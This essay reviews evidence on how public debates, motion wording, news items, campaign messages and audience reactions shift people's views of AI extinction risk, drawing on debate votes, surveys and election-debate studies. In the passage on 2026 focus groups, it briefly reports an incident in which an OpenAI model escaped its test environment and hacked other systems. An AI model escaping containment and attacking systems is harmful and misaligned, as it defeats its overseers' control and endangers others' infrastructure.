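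All of these accounts predict a modest fall in support for the motion. Support would also fall if both sides switched at the same rate, because more people started in favour, so one vote can't show which explanation is right. The organisers would have needed to ask other questions. If von Wendt is right, Mitchell's presence should have made LeCun seem more moderate and more credible to listeners, and those who changed sides should mostly have adopted his view rather than hers. A researcher could test this by showing some people the full debate and others a version without Mitchell's speeches. Intelligence Squared's archive could also help, because teammates must have agreed with each other much more in some debates than in others.

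### Debaters who come to believe their side

Listeners can hardly help noticing how sure each speaker seems, whatever they think of the arguments. Arguing for a position can itself make a speaker more confident, so listeners could be wrong if they make the natural assumption that the confidence comes from good evidence.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this at four international debating competitions, with 473 debaters and 19 motions. Organisers assigned the sides at random and gave debaters 15 minutes to prepare, so any difference in belief between the sides must come from the assignment or from chance. Just before the speeches, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. One statement, for a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey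 thought Europe's passport-free Schengen Area did the UK more harm than good. Accurate answers improved the debaters' chance of winning a cash prize.

At the start of the tournaments, debaters who would later argue for and against a motion had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for it thought facts that supported it were about seven percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about six points more confident that their side would win the parallel debates in other rooms, which their own skill couldn't affect. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros did not clearly reduce either gap.

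An hour of debate didn't clearly reduce these gaps either. Afterwards, the gap in factual beliefs was about five points, a drop that could be due to chance, and the gap in confidence was about eight. The debaters had listened to each other, since they could now list more arguments for the other side. The debates did seem to reduce disagreement that came from the debaters' own politics. Before speaking, debaters whose politics matched the motion gave facts that supported it 4.6 points more credence than the other debaters did. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that many debaters had to argue against their own politics, so the debate didn't reinforce that difference.

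The gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large among the more experienced debaters as among the others, but the gap in confidence about their side was no smaller. Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side. These debaters may have scored higher because believing what they said made them more convincing, or because they knew more facts that supported their side.

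Bengio and LeCun chose their sides rather than being assigned them at random, presumably because they found the evidence for those sides better. But they have spent far longer than 15 minutes defending their beliefs in public. The experiment shows that a sincere, well-informed person can become more confident for reasons unrelated to the truth, though it doesn't show whether the effect builds up over years or stops at a few points.

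A speaker's confidence is evidence for a claim only to the extent that people who are right sound confident more often than people who are wrong. Suppose 90% of public advocates sound certain when they are right and 80% sound certain when they are wrong. A listener who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only 53% after hearing an advocate who sounds certain. In Toronto, Tegmark and LeCun firmly defended estimates of the risk that were so far apart that at least one of them had to be badly wrong.

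A speaker's change of mind may tell listeners more. Bengio told the Toronto audience that he had long believed superintelligence was far off and had reconsidered after ChatGPT and GPT-4. If he had argued for the earlier view, self-persuasion would have made it harder to give up, so something must have outweighed that effect. The same would be true of a researcher who warned about extinction for years and then stopped believing in the risk.

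## How the wording of the motion and the description of the danger matter

The wording of a motion decides how much each side has to prove. The side with the burden of proof loses if listeners end up unsure. In Toronto the motion was that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Something can be a threat without being probable, so Bengio and Tegmark only had to show that the chance of catastrophe was too large to ignore. LeCun and Mitchell had to show that it was close to zero, as LeCun tried to do with his asteroid comparison. If the motion had been "Extinction from AI is likely", the worried side would have had to argue for a chance above 50%, and the sceptics could have won just by raising doubts.

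### One listener, four motions

Consider a listener who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and how she would vote on four motions:

| Motion | What its supporters have to show | Her vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses an existential threat | The chance is too large to ignore | Probably for |
| Extinction from AI is likely | The chance is above 50% | Against |
| Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Effort would reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile | Almost certainly for |
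| Superintelligence should be banned | A ban would work, and would prevent more harm than it causes | Either way |

She would support the "threat" motion unless she took "threat" to mean something that will probably happen, as Graham did at first. She would oppose the "likely" motion even if a speaker persuaded her that the chance was 40%.

The "priority" motion takes very little to support. If a serious effort could remove a tenth of a 5% risk, it would cut the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 40 million lives on average. Even at a risk of 0.1%, the same effort would save 800,000. Someone who reasons this way would vote against the motion only if they thought that nothing would reduce the risk, that the money would do more good elsewhere, or that the risk is tiny. At one in 100 million, Tegmark's figure for the asteroid, the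 effort would save about eight lives.

Her vote on a ban is the hardest to predict. Let *p* be her estimate of the risk, *e* the fraction of it that a ban would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened, and *G* the benefits of superintelligence that the ban would give up. She should vote for the ban if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *G*

If a ban would remove half of a 5% risk, *L* has to be more than 40 times *G*. If other countries kept building and a ban removed only a tenth of the risk, *L* would have to be more than 200 times *G*. She may well think extinction is that bad, but two people who agree on 5% can vote differently because they disagree about enforcement or about what superintelligence would be good for. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a summary of focus groups held that summer, reports that some conservative men worried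 that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself.

People who propose a ban want to change what companies may do, so they normally carry the burden of proof. Organisers could move it to the other side with the motion "Companies should be free to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it". A listener who rejects anything unproven would vote against both the ban and this motion, and so seem to side with the companies in the first debate and against them in the second.

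The same audience, with the same beliefs, can therefore vote very differently depending on the motion's wording. Suppose an audience has 100 people, of whom 30 put the risk below 1%, 45 put it at 5%, 15 at 20% and 10 above 50%. If a 1% chance counts as a threat and "likely" means above 50%, 70 people support the "threat" motion and only ten support the "likely" one. Now suppose a debate raises the 45 people's estimate from 5% to 10%. Nearly half the audience has doubled its estimate, but neither vote changes, because both figures lie between the two thresholds.

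Surveys show people reacting to the wording as well as to the risk. The "global priority" sentence that Kestin and Soares later used at Harvard, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in May 2023, puts the danger from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The researchers then showed the sentence to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23.4% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison, including one who wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Some of these people may have disagreed because of the comparison rather than because they opposed doing something about AI.

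The answer options can also affect results when people are asked for a probability instead of a vote. AI Impacts found that people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because the buttons included "<1%" and "1–5%", which made small numbers seem reasonable. At Harvard the lowest range was "under 5%", so a sceptic whose estimate fell from 4% to 0.1% would have appeared not to move.

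### A few minutes of alarming news

Speakers and journalists also choose how to describe the danger. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce existential risk, ran ten online surveys, each of 50 people, in the United States and the Netherlands (*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 2023). Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a stronger effect than articles, by an average of 4.8 points.

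The 6.8-point rise that the Existential Risk Observatory found is about five times what AI Impacts got from one short argument. It is about the same as the rise in the mean estimate at Harvard, though the median there rose by 20 points. But the Observatory had no control group, and people who have just watched a video about extinction can easily guess why they are seeing the same question again. The Observatory also counted how many people gave a higher percentage the second time, and treated a lower answer as no effect. That count would be positive even if everyone answered at random. One reader of the study warned that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are unusually liberal and educated.

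The comparison between video and text is also weak, because the items differed in content, length and speaker. A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seems to have done especially well. One reader credited Hawking's reputation, and another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appeared in the clip. A fairer test would compare a video with its own transcript.

*AI x-risk in the news*, Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up from April 2023, reports results for 350 Americans who each saw one of seven articles or videos. Average estimates rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the item. The Observatory thought that trusted outlets had more effect, but *Time* published both Yudkowsky's article, which had the largest rise, and one of the two with the smallest. With only 50 people per item, some of that gap may be chance. The follow-up had no control group either, and the Observatory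 did not go back to participants after either round to see whether their new estimates had lasted.

### Do extinction stories crowd out nearer harms?

Critics of the extinction case often say that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

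ChatGPT rewrote real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants read five on one topic, either existential risks, immediate harms, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. Not every experiment included every question.

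| What people rated | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only three of these results remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests: both results from the first experiment and the 0.25 rise in the third. All three are increases, one of them in concern about immediate harm.

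The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the margin of error, judging by the reported p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That range is hard to reconcile with a true fall of 0.42.

In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about the same. Some participants probably didn't take the existential outcomes literally, since anyone picturing the death of everyone on Earth would surely have rated it worse than job losses or misinformation.

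Rating scales are also a lenient test, because people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but those results aren't in the article's main text.

In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a writer who fears extinction goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the narrower conclusion that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The argument that institutions are distracted depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*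 (2025) sets out and questions. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk, and a survey of newspaper readers can't show which explanation is right.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that campaigners should talk about jobs, children and relationships instead. They hope that public worry about these issues will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

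Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people may not act on warnings about AI: they avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so don't see how fast AI could improve, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The paper draws these reasons from research on other subjects and doesn't test them on AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines warning of extinction made participants think AI more capable of causing it, which should not have happened if people routinely dismissed such warnings, as the first reason implies. But people can accept that a danger exists and still do nothing about it, which is Trippenbach and colleagues' main concern.

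An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

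These scores are relative, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had worked. The study had no control group, and participants had no chance to sign or send anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the worry with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs, the top-scoring theme, may therefore also be poor at mobilising people.

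The resulting laws might also do little to prevent extinction. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found that 76% of American voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. A company could fully comply with such a law while building superintelligence. Personal stories carry a similar risk. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested AI-assisted stories that made distant policy risks feel close, and some participants became absorbed in a personal predicament and lost sight of the policy.

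Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They have a campaign strategy to promote, though no incentive to play down extinction, and they write that "we need to mobilize at least some groups of the public". In *Messages, frames and messengers*, Ben, a nonprofit communications worker sympathetic to their findings, calls their paper "a single research report arguing for one mobilisation strategy".

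Campaigners who talk directly about extinction reply that most people have never heard the case properly. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap". Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, says that when he tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", they usually want to hear more.

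Their measured results are mostly audience figures. ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million. A video by Drew Spartz flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after "murder" replaced "blackmail" in the title. These figures show that people will click on such videos, but they don't measure what viewers believe or do afterwards. MikhailSamin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, comes closer to measuring belief with a chatbot that asks users whether it changed their minds, but only 24 had answered.

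### Belief, priority and action

A message can change how likely people think a catastrophe is without bringing it to mind more often. In the Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up, 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist* moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction, compared with about 30% of those who saw a Fox News video, but both items raised the average estimate of the risk by about eight points.

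The Existential Risk Observatory has since tracked how readily Americans think of AI as an extinction risk by asking roughly 300 people to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The last rise is too large to attribute to chance, and it weakens Trippenbach and colleagues' November 2025 claim that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. But the Observatory attributes the rise to faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI, not to campaigners. Someone who names AI as one of the three events may also still think it has almost no chance of killing everyone.

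The messages that change people's beliefs can also differ from those that change their support for action. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment from a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mixture of the two, or nothing.

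The frightening article raised estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, even though readers found it less credible than the other articles. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator compared with the control group. That support was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

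Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences.

Randomised tests from 2026 mostly concern nearer-term harms or party politics, and their organisers publish few effect sizes. Toscano and Stone told each of about 6,200 Americans that a Democratic or Republican candidate held a particular position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, but Toscano and Stone report the results only in charts and advise taking what people say about switching votes "with a grain of salt".

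Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos. Videos attacking corporations and billionaires over AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. ITIF, an industry-friendly think tank, calls the work a Democratic messaging document in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). Whether or not that is fair, a change in party support is weak evidence of a change in beliefs about extinction. Blue Rose also found that voters ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the past year.

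The closest 2026 test of catastrophic messages was not randomised. In July, Engagious played conservatives and liberals a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no number, and it also changed other parts of the script.

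If the incident did make the difference, the important contrast may be between abstract and concrete dangers rather than between extinction and job losses. Trippenbach and colleagues accept a similar point about nuclear war. They say *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, moved the public because people already knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This fits the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which found that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A speaker who wants such rules may therefore gain little by raising the audience's estimate of extinction risk. Persuading supporters to give the issue higher priority would be more useful.

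Single-sitting tests probably also overstate a message's effect in everyday life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one open conversation with an AI assistant inside a survey moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. When an assistant tried to persuade people subtly during eight weeks of ordinary use, the effect was about a tenth as large. The conversations weren't about AI risk, but debate audiences, like the survey participants and unlike people scrolling past a clip, have agreed to concentrate on one subject.

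## What televised election debates do to viewers

Televised election debates reach millions of people, and researchers have surveyed voters for weeks before and after them. This makes election debates the best test of whether a debate still affects viewers once they return to ordinary life. The parallel with debates about AI risk is loose, because election viewers are choosing between people rather than judging a claim, and many already support a party.

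### Two months of campaigning, one evening of debate

The largest study of televised election debates found no effect on how people voted. *How do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2023) combined surveys from 62 elections in ten rich democracies, starting with the United States in 1952. Every day before each election, interviewers asked a new group of people how they meant to vote, and after the election they asked the same people how they had voted. The surveys collected 253,000 statements of intention, about 80% of them followed by a second answer after the election.

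Le Pennec and Pons call a voter consistent if the two answers match. Of those interviewed 60 days before an election, 71% were consistent, compared with 88% of those interviewed the day before. So at least 17% of voters settled on their choice in the last two months. The figure would be 29% if the 12% who were inconsistent the day before all decided at the very end, but some of them may have misreported an answer.

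When asked afterwards, a much higher share of voters, 48%, said they had made up their minds during the campaign. But in surveys that began earlier, two-thirds of the people who said this had already named their eventual choice more than 60 days before the election. People who say a debate changed their minds may be similarly mistaken, which is a good reason to ask for their opinions before and after the debate instead.

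Opinions on policy barely moved during the campaigns. Le Pennec and Pons compared answers to 46 policy questions asked both before and after an election, and people interviewed late in the campaign were no more consistent in their answers than people interviewed early. But voters changed their minds about which issue mattered most, and probably about the candidates too. Someone can keep the same views on tax and immigration but switch parties because they now care more about immigration. A debate on AI could likewise change how important people think the issue is without changing which laws they support.

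Le Pennec and Pons examined 56 debates from 31 elections in seven countries to isolate the debates' effect. Consistency rises by about a quarter of a point a day as an election approaches, so simply comparing people interviewed just before a debate with people interviewed just after it would overstate the debate's effect. Between the day before a debate and the third day after it, consistency would rise by about one point even if nobody had watched.

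Le Pennec and Pons removed this drift with an event study, which works because the debates took place at different times, from 44 days to five days before the vote. Suppose one country holds its debate 30 days before its election and another 20 days before. The second country then shows how voters change around day 30 when there is no debate. Combining many elections gives the normal change for each day, and any extra change just after a debate is an estimate of the debate's effect.

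Voters' consistency was on average 0.7 points lower in the three days after a debate than on the day of the debate, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of half a point, so a typical debate contributed at most about 3% of the 17-point rise in consistency over the last two months.

Le Pennec and Pons chose this measure partly because it can detect voters moving in opposite directions. Suppose a debate permanently moves ten voters from the left-wing candidate to the right-wing one and ten others the other way. An ordinary poll would show no change, and neither would the vote totals in an Oxford-style debate. But all 20 voters would now name the candidate they eventually vote for, so consistency would rise. Opposing shifts are therefore a weak explanation for the lack of an effect, though they could still hide one if some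 voters moved towards their final choice while others moved temporarily away from theirs.

Debates may have temporarily moved the parties' predicted vote shares, which changed by about 1.4 points more per day than usual in the three days after a debate. This result is only borderline significant, and the shares also changed more than usual the day before debates. Le Pennec and Pons found no lasting effect in close races, among young voters or among people who said they had watched. Their estimates for individual debates were spread smoothly around zero, and no debate stood out as having decided an election.

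### Why other studies find effects

Many earlier studies found that debates change viewers. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Benoit, Hansen and Verser combined the results of studies of American presidential debates (33 studies, according to Reason's *Are Presidential Debates Always a Waste of Time?*). They found that watching a debate taught people about the issues and increased the number they used to judge the candidates. It could also affect which issues people thought important, which candidate's positions they preferred, how they saw the candidates' personalities and whom they intended to vote for. It had no significant effect on how competent they thought the candidates were.

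The findings differ partly because researchers measured different outcomes. A viewer can learn where two candidates stand on the minimum wage, find one of them warmer than expected, and still vote as planned. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Benoit and colleagues found effects on vote preference as well. Le Pennec and Pons also found no effect on beliefs about the candidates or on which issues voters thought most important.

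A second difference is who watches. In a laboratory, everyone in the debate group sees the debate, but official ratings for the debates in Le Pennec and Pons's study suggest that an average of 22% of the population watched each one. In an electorate of 1,000 people, that would be 220 viewers. If 20 of them changed their preferred candidate that evening, that would be 9% of viewers, which would look like a large effect in a laboratory. If 15 of those 20 returned to their original choice within a few days, five lasting changes would remain, or 0.5% of the electorate. That is the largest effect consistent with Le Pennec and Pons's results.

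The setting and the delay before opinions were measured may have affected the results of two experiments. Fridkin and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 145 people during the last presidential debate of 2004. According to Le Pennec and Pons, the participants' immediate opinions of the candidates changed a great deal. Mullainathan and colleagues encouraged a random selection of 505 New York City voters to watch the final debate of the 2005 mayoral election at home. The encouragement increased viewing, but opinions of the candidates did not differ significantly between voters who were encouraged and those who were not. Discussion and news coverage may have reached both groups afterwards and made their opinions more alike.

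Earlier researchers may also have counted ordinary shifts in opinion during a campaign as effects of debates. Le Pennec and Pons criticise studies that compare polls before and after a debate without allowing for these shifts. In studies that compare viewers with non-viewers, the two groups may already differ because people choose whether to watch. Combining 33 studies reduces random error but can't remove a bias that many of them share.

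The experiments are therefore better evidence than the event study of what viewers think when the debate ends, but weaker evidence of who wins elections. The Toronto and Harvard measurements are much more like the experiments, because everyone in the hall heard the speakers and the organisers polled the audience again that night or soon after.

### Applause, laughter and a line on the screen

Viewers judge a debate partly by how other people seem to be reacting. Fein, Goethals and Kugler tested this in four experiments in *Social Influence on Political Judgments* (2007). Druckman had earlier found, in *The Power of Television Images*, that seeing Kennedy and Nixon changed who people thought had won.

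In the first two, some participants watched a debate as broadcast, and others watched a version without the candidates' one-liners or without the audience's reaction to them. Ronald Reagan was famous for such lines, but participants who didn't hear the laughter and applause did not consider his jokes "particularly noteworthy", according to a finding quoted in *Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response* (Stewart, Eubanks and colleagues, 2018).

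In the third experiment, groups of 15 to 20 students watched parts of a 1984 debate between Reagan and Walter Mondale. They turned dials to show their opinions and saw a moving line that supposedly showed the group's average. Fein and colleagues had programmed the line to favour one candidate, and students thought that whichever candidate it favoured had performed better.

For the last experiment, students watched a live debate from the 1992 campaign between Bill Clinton and George H. W. Bush. They sat in three classrooms, two of which contained people whom the researchers had told to cheer for one candidate and boo the other. Scienceline's *Televised Debates* (2017) reports how far ahead of Bush the students rated Clinton's performance:

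| Planted viewers in the room | Clinton's lead in ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 23 points |
| Supporting Clinton | 51 points |
| Supporting Bush | 6 points |

The planted viewers moved Clinton's lead by up to 28 points but didn't reverse it. Fein told Scienceline that even the researchers, who knew about the trick, left their rooms with different ideas of how the debate had gone. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because there was only one room of each kind. If one genuine student in the pro-Bush room had made a good joke about Clinton, everyone there would have heard it, and the ratings would have changed for a reason unrelated to the experiment.

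Broadcasters have used real versions of the moving line. Schechner reports in *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone* that CNN showed about 9.2 million viewers the live reactions of 25 undecided Ohio voters during a 2008 presidential debate. Dan Schill, one of the researchers who ran CNN's panels, doubted that laboratory findings applied to real voters, who have much more at stake than students in an artificial experiment.

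Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, answered part of this objection by using a live debate shortly before an election. On 29 April 2010, 150 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, watched the last of that year's three British party leaders' debates. Davis and colleagues randomly assigned them to two lecture theatres and added a fake approval line to the broadcast in each, one favouring the prime minister, Gordon Brown, and the other favouring Nick Clegg, leader of the Liberal Democrats. Each line rose 25% more steeply and fell 25% less steeply while its favoured candidate was speaking, and did the reverse for the others, so both were biased against the third leader, David Cameron.

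| Candidate favoured by the line | Said Brown won | Said Clegg won | Said Cameron won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 35% | 13% |
| Clegg | 9% | 79% | 4% |

In larger national polls, Cameron was the most common choice as winner. The next day, Davis and colleagues polled 61 other students who had watched the debate elsewhere, and their answers divided much more evenly among the three leaders. The line influenced students' choice of winner, even among those who said they disagreed with it.

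The line also affected which leader students wanted as prime minister. Over a third had no preference before the debate and only 10% had none afterwards, and most of the undecided moved towards the leader their line favoured. The effect remained when Davis and colleagues excluded the undecided students. Only 13% of the students were sure that the researchers had manipulated the line. But the line mattered less than existing opinions, since students' preferences before the debate were the best predictor of whom they named as the winner.

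Davis and colleagues conclude that the line influenced voting intentions too, but their evidence is weaker. They asked students how much the debate would influence their vote, and people overestimate how much campaigns influence them. The researchers also had to tell everyone about the deception that evening, so they couldn't find out whether the effect would have lasted until election day. As in Fein's classroom experiment, only one room of students watched each version, and they could hear each other's reactions.

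A genuine line can also mislead, because it usually represents very few people. The broadcaster ITV based its 2010 line on 20 undecided voters. If they were a random sample, their average would have a margin of error about seven times as wide as that of a 1,000-person poll.

Applause may influence viewers more than laughter does. Stewart, Eubanks and colleagues asked 34 people in West Texas to use dials to rate the speaker while watching the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016. Viewers liked the speaker more when the studio audience applauded, but laughter made no clear difference. But audiences applaud lines they like, so the viewers may have been responding to those lines rather than to the applause.

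Experiments on laughter have had mixed results. In *Laughter and effective presidential leadership*, Stewart, Dye and Senior removed the audience's laughter from a 1984 television news story about Reagan. Viewers of the edited story thought he was less warm but no less competent. In a second experiment, whose plans the researchers had published in advance, the laughter had no effect on how charismatic he seemed.

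These experiments all concern politicians. The study closest to a debate on AI is by Axsom and colleagues, who played people an argument about whether offenders should go to prison or receive probation. According to Stewart, Eubanks and colleagues, enthusiastic applause on the recording affected listeners' opinions of the policy. Listeners seemed to reason that an argument others found convincing was probably right. This can be reasonable if the others know more about the subject, but applause in a debate often comes from people who already agreed with the speaker.

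### The coverage afterwards

Many people learn about a debate only from the reports and clips that follow it. MPR News' *Can Americans live without political theater?* (2011) notes that journalists are more likely to report moments when the audience reacts, such as Lloyd Bentsen telling Dan Quayle "You're no Jack Kennedy". Audience reactions can therefore affect which moments reach people who didn't watch the debate.

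Coverage can also change what people think of a debate they have watched in full. In an experiment during the 2016 election, Ethan Porter found that the commentary after a debate changed voters' views as much as the debate itself did, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Presidential Debates Influence Voters* (2019). Viewers of Fox News came away with quite different impressions from viewers of the more liberal MSNBC, but this did not change whom they supported. Le Pennec and Pons report that in another experiment on post-debate coverage, by Gross, Porter and Wood, the effects on how people rated the candidates' performances faded quickly.

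Kugler and Goethals (2008), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Debating*, found that news stories before a debate also affected how viewers rated the candidates' performances. Viewers who enjoy thinking hard responded to stories explaining why a candidate's apparent weakness might turn out to be a strength, and ignored simple predictions that the candidate would do well. Viewers who don't enjoy thinking hard responded to the simple predictions and ignored the explanations. Campaigns often predict that their own candidate will struggle, so that an average performance will seem impressive. This usually backfired, because viewers thought the performance was weak.

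Some researchers think most of a debate's effect comes from media coverage. In Pacific Standard's *Apparently Everybody Wins in Presidential Debates*, a researcher named Perrella argues that the effect may come from the discussion afterward, when the media can pick a winner and the public may accept their choice. He gives the example of Gerald Ford, who said in a 1976 debate that the Soviet Union did not dominate Eastern Europe and refused to admit his mistake when journalists pointed it out.

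But Le Pennec and Pons's results also count against a large effect of debate coverage on votes. They compared everyone interviewed before a debate with everyone interviewed after it, whether or not they had watched, so their estimates include the effects of news reports and conversations in the following days. They still suspect that voters change their minds over a whole campaign because of the media, campaign workers and friends. They infer this mostly by elimination, having found no effect from debates or from 27 natural and technological disasters, and did not directly measure the influence of the media, campaign workers or friends.

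### What carries over to AI risk

The lack of an effect on votes is the finding least likely to apply to AI risk, because party loyalty keeps voters from switching. Few people have supported a position on AI catastrophe for 20 years or inherited one from their parents. People who identified strongly with a party changed less over a campaign than others did. In the United States, where nearly every election is between the same two parties, the rise in consistency was about two-thirds smaller than in the other countries, although American campaigns spend far more money.

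Election debates also seem to have more effect when voters have fewer other ways to choose between candidates. Benoit, Hansen and Verser found larger effects in primary debates, where viewers can't rely on party loyalty because the candidates belong to the same party. Le Pennec and Pons cite experiments in low-income democracies, where researchers showed people debates between parliamentary candidates on smartphones or at public gatherings, or broadcast them on the radio. These debates had substantial effects on votes, perhaps because people had little other information about the candidates. An audience that is new to AI risk is in a similar position. The Harvard results, where people who had known less beforehand changed their estimates more, fit this pattern, as do the larger swings that Drutman found in Oxford-style debates on science.

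Opinions that change easily can also change back. Someone who raises their estimate of the risk after a debate will later hear other experts, read the news and talk to sceptical friends. A voter's party loyalty gives them a stable view to return to, but a person with no settled view of AI may end up agreeing with whoever they heard last. A large shift immediately after a debate is therefore weak evidence of what the audience will think in a month.

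It is less clear whether policy opinions would be as stable after a debate on AI. Election surveys mostly ask about long-standing disputes, such as the minimum wage, and candidates argue about a dozen of them in one debate. A debate on AI covers a single question, which many listeners have never considered in detail. That leaves more opportunity to change opinions on policy, except where most of the audience already agrees, as it does on safety tests.

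Other people's reactions probably matter at least as much in a debate on AI risk. Davis and colleagues note that such reactions have less influence on people who have a personal stake in the outcome or firm opinions, and more on people who are uncertain. A listener who can't judge whether an AI system would hide its aims may take laughter at a speaker's answer as a sign that the answer was silly. An anonymous second vote removes the pressure to be seen agreeing with one's neighbours, but people cast it after hearing them clap, so the applause can still influence them. In Toronto, anyone who emailed a vote after the show of hands had also seen a hall that looked evenly divided, which may have drawn some votes towards the sceptics.

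A simple experiment could measure this effect for AI. Researchers could show one group a recording of the Toronto debate with the audience's reactions and another group the same recording without them, then ask both groups to estimate the risk. Any difference between the two groups' estimates would show how much the audience's reactions influenced viewers.

Party loyalty may soon affect views on AI risk. In YouGov's newer American figures, concern about AI ending humanity has grown only among liberals, so they are 17 points more likely than conservatives to be concerned. The split is by ideology rather than party, and people differ more in how worried they are than in what they want done. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards. If Republicans make up about 30% of adults, more than half of them must have been in favour, even if the other 14%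 of Americans were all Republicans. Engagious likewise found that both conservatives and liberals supported all six of its proposed safety policies.

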